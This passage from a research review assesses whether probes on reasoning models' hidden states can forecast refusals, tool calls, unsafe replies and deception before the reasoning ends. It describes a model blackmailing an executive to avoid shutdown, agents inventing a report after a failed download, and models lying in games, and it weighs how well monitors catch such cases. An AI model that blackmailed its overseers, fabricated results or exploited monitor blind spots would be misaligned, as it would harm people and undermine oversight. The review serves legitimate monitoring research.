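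Other text-only baselines are much weaker. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, probes at the first token of reasoning predicted refusals with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95, and the text-only control was close to chance for most models. But the control saw only the first word the model generated, while the hidden state also reflects the whole request. The comparison shows that the first word alone doesn't predict the outcome, but the text of the request still might.

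Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the finished solution had an AUROC of 0.95. From the first step alone, the probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words of that step. Expressed confidence was nearly as high in wrong solutions as in right ones (4.55 and 4.87 out of 5). They conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them.

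However, the word classifier was not given the problem. A probe that recognised hard problems could beat it without detecting any error, and so might a classifier given both the problem and the first step. The 0.79 is also uncertain, since it comes from 89 solutions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. On the same solutions, the probe for the complete text reached only 0.80.

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had models solve each of 50 problems five times. For four ordinary models, wrong solutions got higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences correspond to a within-problem AUROC of 0.54 to 0.69. The probes therefore detect something about individual solutions, but much less than 0.95 suggests. For a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version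 of DeepSeek-R1, right solutions got higher error scores than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers often keep all runs of a question on the same side of the train-test split to stop probes from memorising particular questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that this changed its probes' accuracy by less than two percentage points, and concluded that they don't rely on features of the question. But even with this split, a probe can learn what difficult questions have in common.

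### Whether restarts would agree

Only restarts can show that an outcome is settled, and neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report any. The lack of restarts matters little for anachronisms, where the AUROC is close to 1, but more for tool calls. Under the assumptions used earlier, an AUROC of 0.90 is possible even if both outcomes are equally likely for 45% of the prompts.

Without restarts, the same probe result fits two accounts. Either the reasoning never had a chance of changing the outcome, or the prompt made one outcome more likely and the reasoning determined which one the model reached.

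Studies that repeated runs have found some outcomes settled, as with Jo's car-wash question, and others open, as with the news forecasts. In Yuan and colleagues' difficulty test, each model produced both right and wrong solutions for between 13 and 24 of the 50 problems. At least a quarter of the problems were therefore open at the start, and five samples will have missed some other open problems.

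*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* ran a larger test of refusals. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight reasoning texts, cut each one after the first 20%, and sampled eight final responses from that point. If a share $q$ of the eight are refusals, $4q(1-q)$ measures how mixed they are, from 0 when they all agree to 1 for an even split. This measure averaged below 0.2, and the researchers conclude that reasoning mostly follows a course set early on.

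This measure gives little information about how settled the outcome was before the reasoning began. Suppose four of the eight reasoning texts always lead to a refusal and the other four never do. The prompt would score 0, even though the model had a 50% chance of refusing at the start. The study also equates cutting the reasoning at 0% with turning reasoning off, which suggests that the model had to respond immediately after each cut. If so, the samples are repeated forced answers rather than resampled outcomes.

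Mendi and Bent's training runs give an indirect estimate of how consistently the model decides whether to speak. During reinforcement learning, they sampled eight complete runs per prompt at temperature 0.8. For about 15 of every 16 prompts, all eight runs earned the same reward. Because there were only two possible actions, this normally means the runs made the same decision. If every prompt were equally consistent, the usual decision would have a probability of about 0.99. With 16 runs per prompt at temperature 1, all runs earned the same reward for only about 3 in 16 prompts, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. These figures are rough because they come from training prompts and a model that was changing.

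At the lower temperature, most decisions were probably close to settled before the reasoning began, although the probe recovered little information about them beyond what was in the text. This is compatible with Mendi and Bent's conclusion, because the model may need to reason to reach its decision even if it reaches the same one nearly every time.

### Steering at every token

Both steering studies took their vectors from pre-reasoning states but added them at every generated token, so a changed outcome could have come about in three ways:

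- The vector changed the initial state, and the effect lasted through the reasoning.
- It changed what the model wrote, and the new text led to a different answer.
- It directly changed the choice of the final answer or action.

Only the first would show that the initial state caused the outcome. If someone whispers "guilty" to a juror throughout a trial and the juror votes to convict, the vote doesn't show that the juror had decided before the trial began.

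Cox and colleagues argue that neither a change in the text nor a change in the final choice alone explains the effect of steering. In some responses, the premises remained true but the conclusion didn't follow from them, which suggests that steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. Steering also led the model to invent false premises that supported its choice, which would not have happened if steering acted only on the final choice.

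But steering would produce the invented premises if it acted through the text, and the unsupported conclusions if it acted on the final choice. Neither pattern requires a lasting change to the initial state. Cox and colleagues recognise most of this. They conclude that the direction is meaningful, affects the answer and is available before the reasoning, but they remain agnostic about whether steering edits an early commitment.

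A better test would change only the initial state. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb, so that Qwen3-8B called a tool for one and replied in text for the other. They then copied hidden states between the two prompts and traced the difference to a state at the final prompt position. But the outcome was the first generated token, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts through intervening reasoning.

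*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an experiment that took the hidden state from just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one candidate and put it in the position just before the model mentioned another. This changed the next candidate mentioned in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap. The paper describes the test as exploratory, but the result shows that a hidden state can strongly affect what the model writes next and have almost no effect on its final answer.

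### Removing the answer from the hidden state

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* argues that an early commitment to an answer does affect the outcome. At each step of the reasoning, the researchers passed the hidden state through the model's final map to words, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They then tried to remove the answer. If $d$ is the direction for the answer's token, with length 1, and $h$ is the hidden state, the edited state is

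$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four layers, and reported the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability. They then counted how often the final answer switched between right and wrong. At the most sensitive layer, the answer switched on 38% of 60 questions from ProsQA, a planning task, for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and on 55% of 20 questions for the 32-billion version. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer switched on at most 10% of questions for any model.

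An edit of strength 1 reduces the component along $d$ to zero, but a strength of 10 turns it into −9 times its original value, which pushes the model hard away from the answer's token. Some outputs broke down as a result. One run repeated fragments of the answer word, and another wrote "wumpu" instead of "wumpus". A model that can't spell its answer will be marked wrong regardless of any earlier decision. The experiment shows that the model needs this direction to write the answer, which is expected because the direction comes from the map that produces the words. Repeating the edit with a random direction at the same strengths would show how much of the effect is specific to the answer, and editing only the start of the run would test for an early commitment.

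Yuan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about their error signal, which they call "diagnostic, not causal". They tried four ways of using it to improve accuracy:

- Removing the error direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the best of 12 solutions with the probe gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
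- Asking the model to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points.
- Mixing in equal parts of a hidden state from a correct solution reduced accuracy to zero for the smaller model and 7% for the larger one, because it made the output incoherent.

Choosing among finished solutions and asking for a retry don't change any hidden state, so they can't show whether the signal has a causal role. A patch that makes the output incoherent can't show this either. One result suggests that the signal does have a causal role. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted the error direction on problems with mixed results, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 33% to 47%. These percentages would fit a sample of 15 problems, so the gain would be two correct answers.

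The causal role of the error signal is therefore still unclear. It may also be the wrong kind of signal for this argument, since there are many ways to get a problem wrong, and removing a sign of error doesn't supply the missing step. But the results are a warning that a direction can predict an outcome well and still be a poor means of changing it.

### A disposition is not yet a decision

Suppose a vegetarian goes to a new restaurant. Before the menu arrives, a friend can predict that she won't order the beef, and will do better than a stranger who has read only the menu. She wouldn't order it on any of a hundred visits, but she might if someone changed her views about meat. All four premises therefore hold for the outcome "no beef". Yet she hasn't chosen her dinner, and when she reads the menu she won't be rationalising a choice she has already made.

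A diner's vegetarianism is a disposition, a standing tendency that leads to a choice when she reads the menu. An early decision would be more specific, such as settling on the mushroom risotto before she sat down. A probe that predicts whether a model will call a tool could be detecting either a disposition or a decision.

An outcome can also be predictable before the model has computed it, as in the earlier example of the long sum. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* predict whether the model will succeed, but they may be detecting only whether the model is good at that kind of problem.

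The distinction is harder to draw for yes-or-no questions. If the hidden states represent "implausible" as soon as the model has read a sentence about sports, there may be nothing left to compute. Cox and colleagues say it is reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from it. This definition is sensible, but it weakens the claim. By the same standard, the vegetarian's principles are a pre-committed order, but that doesn't make her reading of the menu a rationalisation.

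Whether the reasoning is a rationalisation depends on whether its content can change the outcome. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues changed more than half of the answers by substituting misleading reasoning. They rightly reply that an answer can exist before the reasoning and still be changed by it later, just as a person can change their mind after deciding, but reasoning that can change an answer is at least a check on it.

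Mendi and Bent tested whether the content of the reasoning matters or only its presence. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning thus preserved some decisions that would otherwise have changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* introduced an error partway through the reasoning. The error carried through in 28% of cases, the model bypassed it in 45%, and the model corrected it in 27%. An early decision could explain the bypassed errors, but so could the model working out the step again.

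*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that turning reasoning on almost eliminated unnecessary tool calls but increased the number of missed ones, with all three prompt styles tested. As with refusals, a probe could learn such a consistent shift even though the shift depends on the reasoning.

### Which version survives

| Outcome | Readable before reasoning | Compared with the prompt's text | Effect of removing the reasoning |
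|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms and social judgements | Almost perfectly | No | At most 20% of answers change |
| Whether to call a tool | Well | No | More unnecessary calls, fewer missed ones |
| Refusals | Well | No, only with the first generated word | The usual outcome changes for up to 30% of prompts |
| Whether to speak in a conversation | Barely | Yes, with no clear lead on short extracts | The model speaks almost every time |
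| Logic questions and multi-step puzzles | Moderately to not at all | No | Accuracy usually falls, in one case by 24 points |

The claim is strongest for anachronisms and social judgements. On these questions, the model can usually give an answer before it reasons, and its own reasoning rarely changes that answer. A plausible explanation from Cox and colleagues is that a model with limited computation gains little from reworking an answer it is already confident about. This evidence doesn't establish that the reasoning is a rationalisation, because the same models often follow different reasoning when someone supplies it.

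For tool calls and refusals, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the prompt makes the outcome predictable. Nobody has shown how much of this predictability a good reader of the prompt would miss. For the decision to speak and for multi-step puzzles, the model generally needs its reasoning to do well, so little evidence supports the claim that it decided before reasoning.

Researchers could directly test whether a model decides on a tool call before it reasons. They could run each prompt 50 times, keep the prompts where nearly all runs agree, and check whether the probe predicts the action better than a strong language model that sees only the prompt. They could then edit the hidden state only at the last prompt token and let the model reason freely. If this edit reversed the action in most runs, but replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite action reversed it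 in few, that would be strong evidence of an early decision.

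## Forecasting unsafe and deceptive actions

Most of the evidence so far concerns answers that a program can check. Resampling can estimate the probability of an unsafe reply or a lie just as it can for a multiple-choice answer, but someone must first decide which responses count as unsafe or deceptive, often by using another model as a judge. Harmful responses are also rare in ordinary use, so false alarms matter more, and a warning can prevent an action only if it comes before the action.

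### Will the reply be safe?

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. Further training on mathematics and science had weakened the models' safety training, so they refused some requests and complied with others. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden state predicted whether the reply would be safe.

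The metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of replies called safe that were safe) with recall (the share of safe replies that the probe identified). On the StrongReject benchmark, with the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1, the probe scored 69.1 out of 100. The best text monitor, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 52.1, and random guessing scored 27.0. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and human readers.

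These scores measure how well a monitor finds the safe replies, which were the minority. If precision and recall were both 0.69 and 27% of replies were safe, the probe would label about 11% of unsafe replies as safe. The probe's lead over text-based monitors also depends on the measure. For two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had the higher F1, but a text classifier had a slightly to clearly higher area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

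Chan and colleagues got their labels by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and having the model reply immediately. The labels are therefore forced outcomes rather than resampled ones, except where the reasoning was already complete.

Chan and colleagues also tested forecasts of the model's reply up to 50 sentences later. Probes trained for this task had an F1 of about 50 to 60 at that distance after reading 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 after reading five or fewer. Probes trained only on the reply the model gives when forced to answer immediately did even better at predicting later replies. They suggest that the early reasoning may largely determine whether the model complies.

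The result shows that forced replies tend to persist, but the probe may mainly have learned which requests usually draw a refusal. Such a probe already had an F1 of about 50 for predicting the final reply when it was applied before any reasoning.

### The course of a forecast

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) gave each run one label, based on the model's actual reply after it finished reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judged whether the reply was harmful. The researchers computed a probe's forecast at every token, then trained another classifier on features of the resulting curve, including its average, slope, volatility and final value.

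A probe that read only the latest token was very unstable, and its forecasts moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The resampled curve of a sampled run can't keep moving this much, because its total squared change can be at most 0.25 on average, and four moves of 0.26 would already bring the total to 0.27.

To steady the forecast, the researchers kept the highest value that each of the probe's internal features had reached so far. This raised the average AUROC for harmful replies from 0.72 to 0.925, but it also makes early evidence hard to erase. If a model considers complying and then rejects the idea, the features that registered the first thought stay at their peak, and the forecast can fall only if other features rise. Averaging over tokens worked nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.913. (An earlier abstract from Chrabąszcz and colleagues, for the ICML conference, had reported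 that averaging performed close to chance.)

The curve's shape helped most where the original probe was weak. The researchers tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Part of this gain may come from correcting a probe whose forecasts were reversed. On the Aegis dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, and a classifier trained on Aegis curves reached 0.933. Reversing the probe's forecasts would have given 0.693. The second classifier also used Aegis labels, which the probe was not trained on, so a fairer comparison would retrain the probe on them too. The gain for the five Qwen and Llama models was at most 0.02 when the training and test data came from the same source.

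A probe would be most useful when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful, which happened in 3–12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When the alarm threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless replies, both methods caught only about 40% of these harmful ones. If 1% of runs were of this kind and the rest were harmless, the monitor would raise about 40 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 runs.

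### Stated motives and blackmail

Restarting a run can show whether something in the reasoning affects a harmful action or merely accompanies it. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence and restarted the run, the model often expressed the same idea again later, so they kept resampling until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the reasoning.

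Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four resampling attempts. Removing them completely changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the probability of blackmail were 50%, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Plans were harder to remove, and their larger effect became clear only with repeated resampling.

A probe for self-preservation might therefore detect a theme that has little influence on blackmail. It could still forecast blackmail well if the theme is more common in runs that end in blackmail, but this experiment can't test that because every original run ended that way. Macar and colleagues also note that they tested the text, and that the model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

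### A rise without a turning point

Macar and colleagues found a different pattern when a prompt contained a hint. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often, they chose a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of that run's reasoning into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this, adding one more sentence of the reasoning each time.

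The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change, so Macar and colleagues conclude that the effects of hints are cumulative. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in reasoning with a hint.

Choosing runs that ended in the hinted answer guaranteed that the curves would rise, but not that they would rise gradually. The curves show how the copied text affects a model that has not seen the hint, so they are not the outcome curves of the original runs. A probe on an original run uses hidden states that the hint has also influenced. Compared with these curves, the probe could seem to predict the answer early when it had only picked up the hint from the prompt.

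Any method for locating a moment of decision is unreliable when the probability of a lie rises gradually. Suppose it climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 over 35 sentences, by 0.02 per sentence. With 100 restarts per sentence, the largest measured step would typically be about 0.15, and its location would depend largely on sampling noise. A commitment boundary placed there would not identify a sentence that mattered more than the others, and a probe trained to find such steps would learn mostly from noise.

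When the outcome probability rises gradually, a probe trained to forecast it could still follow the curve, but small errors would shift the timing of its alarm. If the alarm goes off at 0.5, a perfect forecast might trigger it at sentence 15, a forecast that is 0.1 too high at sentence 10, and one that is 0.1 too low at sentence 20. If the probability instead jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 in one sentence, neither error would move the alarm. On gradual curves, the distance between forecast and curve is therefore a better measure of the probe than how early or late its alarm goes off.

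The probability of deception seems to jump at a single sentence in some deceptive runs and rise gradually in others. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where lying is advantageous, such as a card game with bluffing and the sale of a faulty car, without telling them to deceive. They restarted runs 50 times from each of about 15 sentence boundaries, chosen to locate the largest rise in the probability of deception. A single sentence raised that probability by more than 0.3 in only 16% of deceptive runs for GPT-OSS-20B and 58% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

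The probability of deception did not necessarily rise gradually in the remaining runs. In the job-offer negotiation, where a candidate can invent a better offer from another company, the 14-billion-parameter version had such a jump in 2% of its deceptive runs and an equally large drop in 64% of its honest runs. This is probably because lying was already the likely outcome at the start, so only the honest runs required a large change in probability. The search also measured only some of the sentences, so it may have missed jumps elsewhere.

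### Forecasting a lie or detecting one

An agent has to summarise a report, but the download fails. By step 6 it has tried twice. In half of all restarts from there, the agent admits the failure, and in the other half it invents the report's contents, so the best possible forecast of fabrication at step 6 is 0.5. In this run, the agent writes an invented summary at step 9, and a probe reading that step could assign fabrication a probability of 1. Detecting the deception at that point can keep the false summary from reaching the user, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted the fabrication.

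*AgentDecept* (2026) is an example of detection. Its probes score every token of the agent's text in a complete run, and the run's score is the highest of these, which can come from the lie itself.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast deception in tasks much like the failed download. The researchers identified the first step where the agent, Qwen3-14B, either reported the problem honestly or began to deceive, and gave their detector only the hidden states from earlier steps. The detector's AUROC was 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven.

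Surprisingly, removing the most recent evidence didn't hurt detection, possibly because only long runs have anything left after the cut, and these may be easier to classify. More importantly, a monitor can't count back from a decisive step that hasn't happened yet. When Li and colleagues counted forward from the start of the run, the average AUROC was 0.512 after one step and 0.800 after ten. This test is closer to what a monitor would face, although the detectors had not been trained on such prefixes.

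The agent ran at temperature 0, so the test can't show whether the detector distinguishes between runs of the same task. Li and colleagues also report no text-only baseline, though the text of an agent's failed attempts may reveal a lot about what it will do.

The researchers then steered the runs that their detector had flagged by adding a vector that pointed from deceptive states towards honest ones. Of 216 runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest became deceptive. Some decisions apparently change under any sizeable disturbance, so steering with random vectors would show how many of the 121 changes were due to the vector's direction.

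### What a truth probe learns

A deception monitor can also compare what a model says with what a probe indicates is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the training data can make such a probe misleading. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so the labels don't determine which of the two the probe learns to predict. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

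Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, ranking almost every case backwards. The information was clearly still there, because a probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had more training examples, however, and may have been reading a stored copy of the bit from the prompt.

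Probes for deception can have the same problem. Suppose researchers tell a model to be honest in half of the runs used to train a probe and to deceive in the other half, and it always complies. The labels "was told to deceive" and "will lie" are then identical. A probe that recognises the instruction will classify similar test runs perfectly, but it may miss a model that lies without being told to.

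Two of Jayabahu's other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, so their answers were false only 47% and 54% of the time, although the game always called for a lie. A probe that had learned to detect rivals would forecast a lie every time and be wrong in about half the cases. To separate being told to deceive from actually deceiving, the training data must include examples of models that were told to deceive but stayed honest, and of models that lied without being told to. Many runs of a single prompt that doesn't tell the model to deceive work even better, because a feature of the prompt can't explain why only some runs end in a lie.

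Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can create false differences between them. Across 14 versions of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs of retrained truth probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another version and left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000.

### A joint test on deceptive runs

No published study appears to compare a probe's forecast of deception with a resampled curve from the same runs. Merrill and Srivastava come closest, since they have both the curves and the hidden states. But their classifiers predict whether the latest sentence caused a jump of more than 0.3 in the curve, not how likely the run is to end in deception. The classifiers' input includes that sentence, so they detect a jump just after it happens. Classifiers that used hidden states had AUROCs of 0.645 to 0.714 on situations they had not been trained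 on.

Merrill and Srivastava's test with human readers suggests that surface text alone can reveal the jumps. The majority of readers expected deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the jump, and in 79% when it included the next sentence. Merrill and Srivastava nevertheless conclude that surface text alone doesn't reveal the jumps, and classifiers based on word frequencies did little better than chance. A joint test therefore needs a text-only baseline that can interpret the text's meaning.

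Such a test could reuse their situations, in which the state of the game determines whether a statement is deceptive. It should leave out their maze task, which counts every move off the shortest path as deception, even an honest mistake. For one open model, the steps could be:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios at random and run each 20 times at an ordinary temperature, with no instruction to deceive.
2. Train the probe on the 16,000 runs from 800 scenarios, using each run's actual ending as the label. Choose the layer and the alarm threshold on these runs, then freeze the probe.
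3. From each of the other 200 scenarios, take four runs at random, whatever their endings. Restart each run 50 times from 15 evenly spaced sentence boundaries, for 600,000 continuations in total.
4. At every boundary, record the probe's forecast, the action the model takes if forced to act at once, and the forecast of a language model fine-tuned on the same training runs but given only the text.
5. Wherever the curve moves by at least 0.3 between neighbouring points, draw 400 new restarts at every sentence boundary in that interval.

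Merrill and Srivastava kept one honest and one deceptive run from each scenario. If a model lies in 10% of runs, a probe trained on such pairs will learn to forecast a 0.5 probability of deception at the start of a run, where the resampled probability is 0.1. Taking runs at random avoids this bias.

With 50 restarts, the estimated probability of a deceptive ending has a standard error of at most 0.07. Merrill and Srivastava found an average error of 0.033 with 50 restarts, but they compared them with a set of 100 that included those 50. Against the true probability, the error would be about 1.4 times as large. Sampling noise adds at most 0.005, on average, to the squared gap between forecast and curve. An analyst can remove this on average by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/49$ at each point, where $\hat p$ is the measured share of deceptive endings.

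The last step uses 400 new restarts on each side of a jump, which keeps the jump's standard error to at most 0.035. That is small enough to check whether the probe's prediction changes at the same sentence. If 200 of the 800 test runs needed this step, with five boundaries each, it would add 400,000 continuations. The total would then be about a million, roughly 1% of the 94 million that Merrill and Srivastava sampled.

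The main result would be the difference between the squared gaps of the probe and the text reader from the curve. If that difference had a standard deviation of 0.05 across scenarios, 200 scenarios would give the average to within about 0.007. A second comparison would use only runs of the same scenario, to check that the probe does more than recognise which situations encourage lying. The study should also include a simple baseline that forecasts the ending from the length of the run so far, as in the tests by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on programming agents.

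Combining the probe's forecast with the text reader's is also worth trying. In the mathematics test by Subhnil and colleagues, adding the probe's score to their text features improved predictions of which runs would be correct. The same combination could improve a deception monitor, even if the probe alone were no better than a good text reader.
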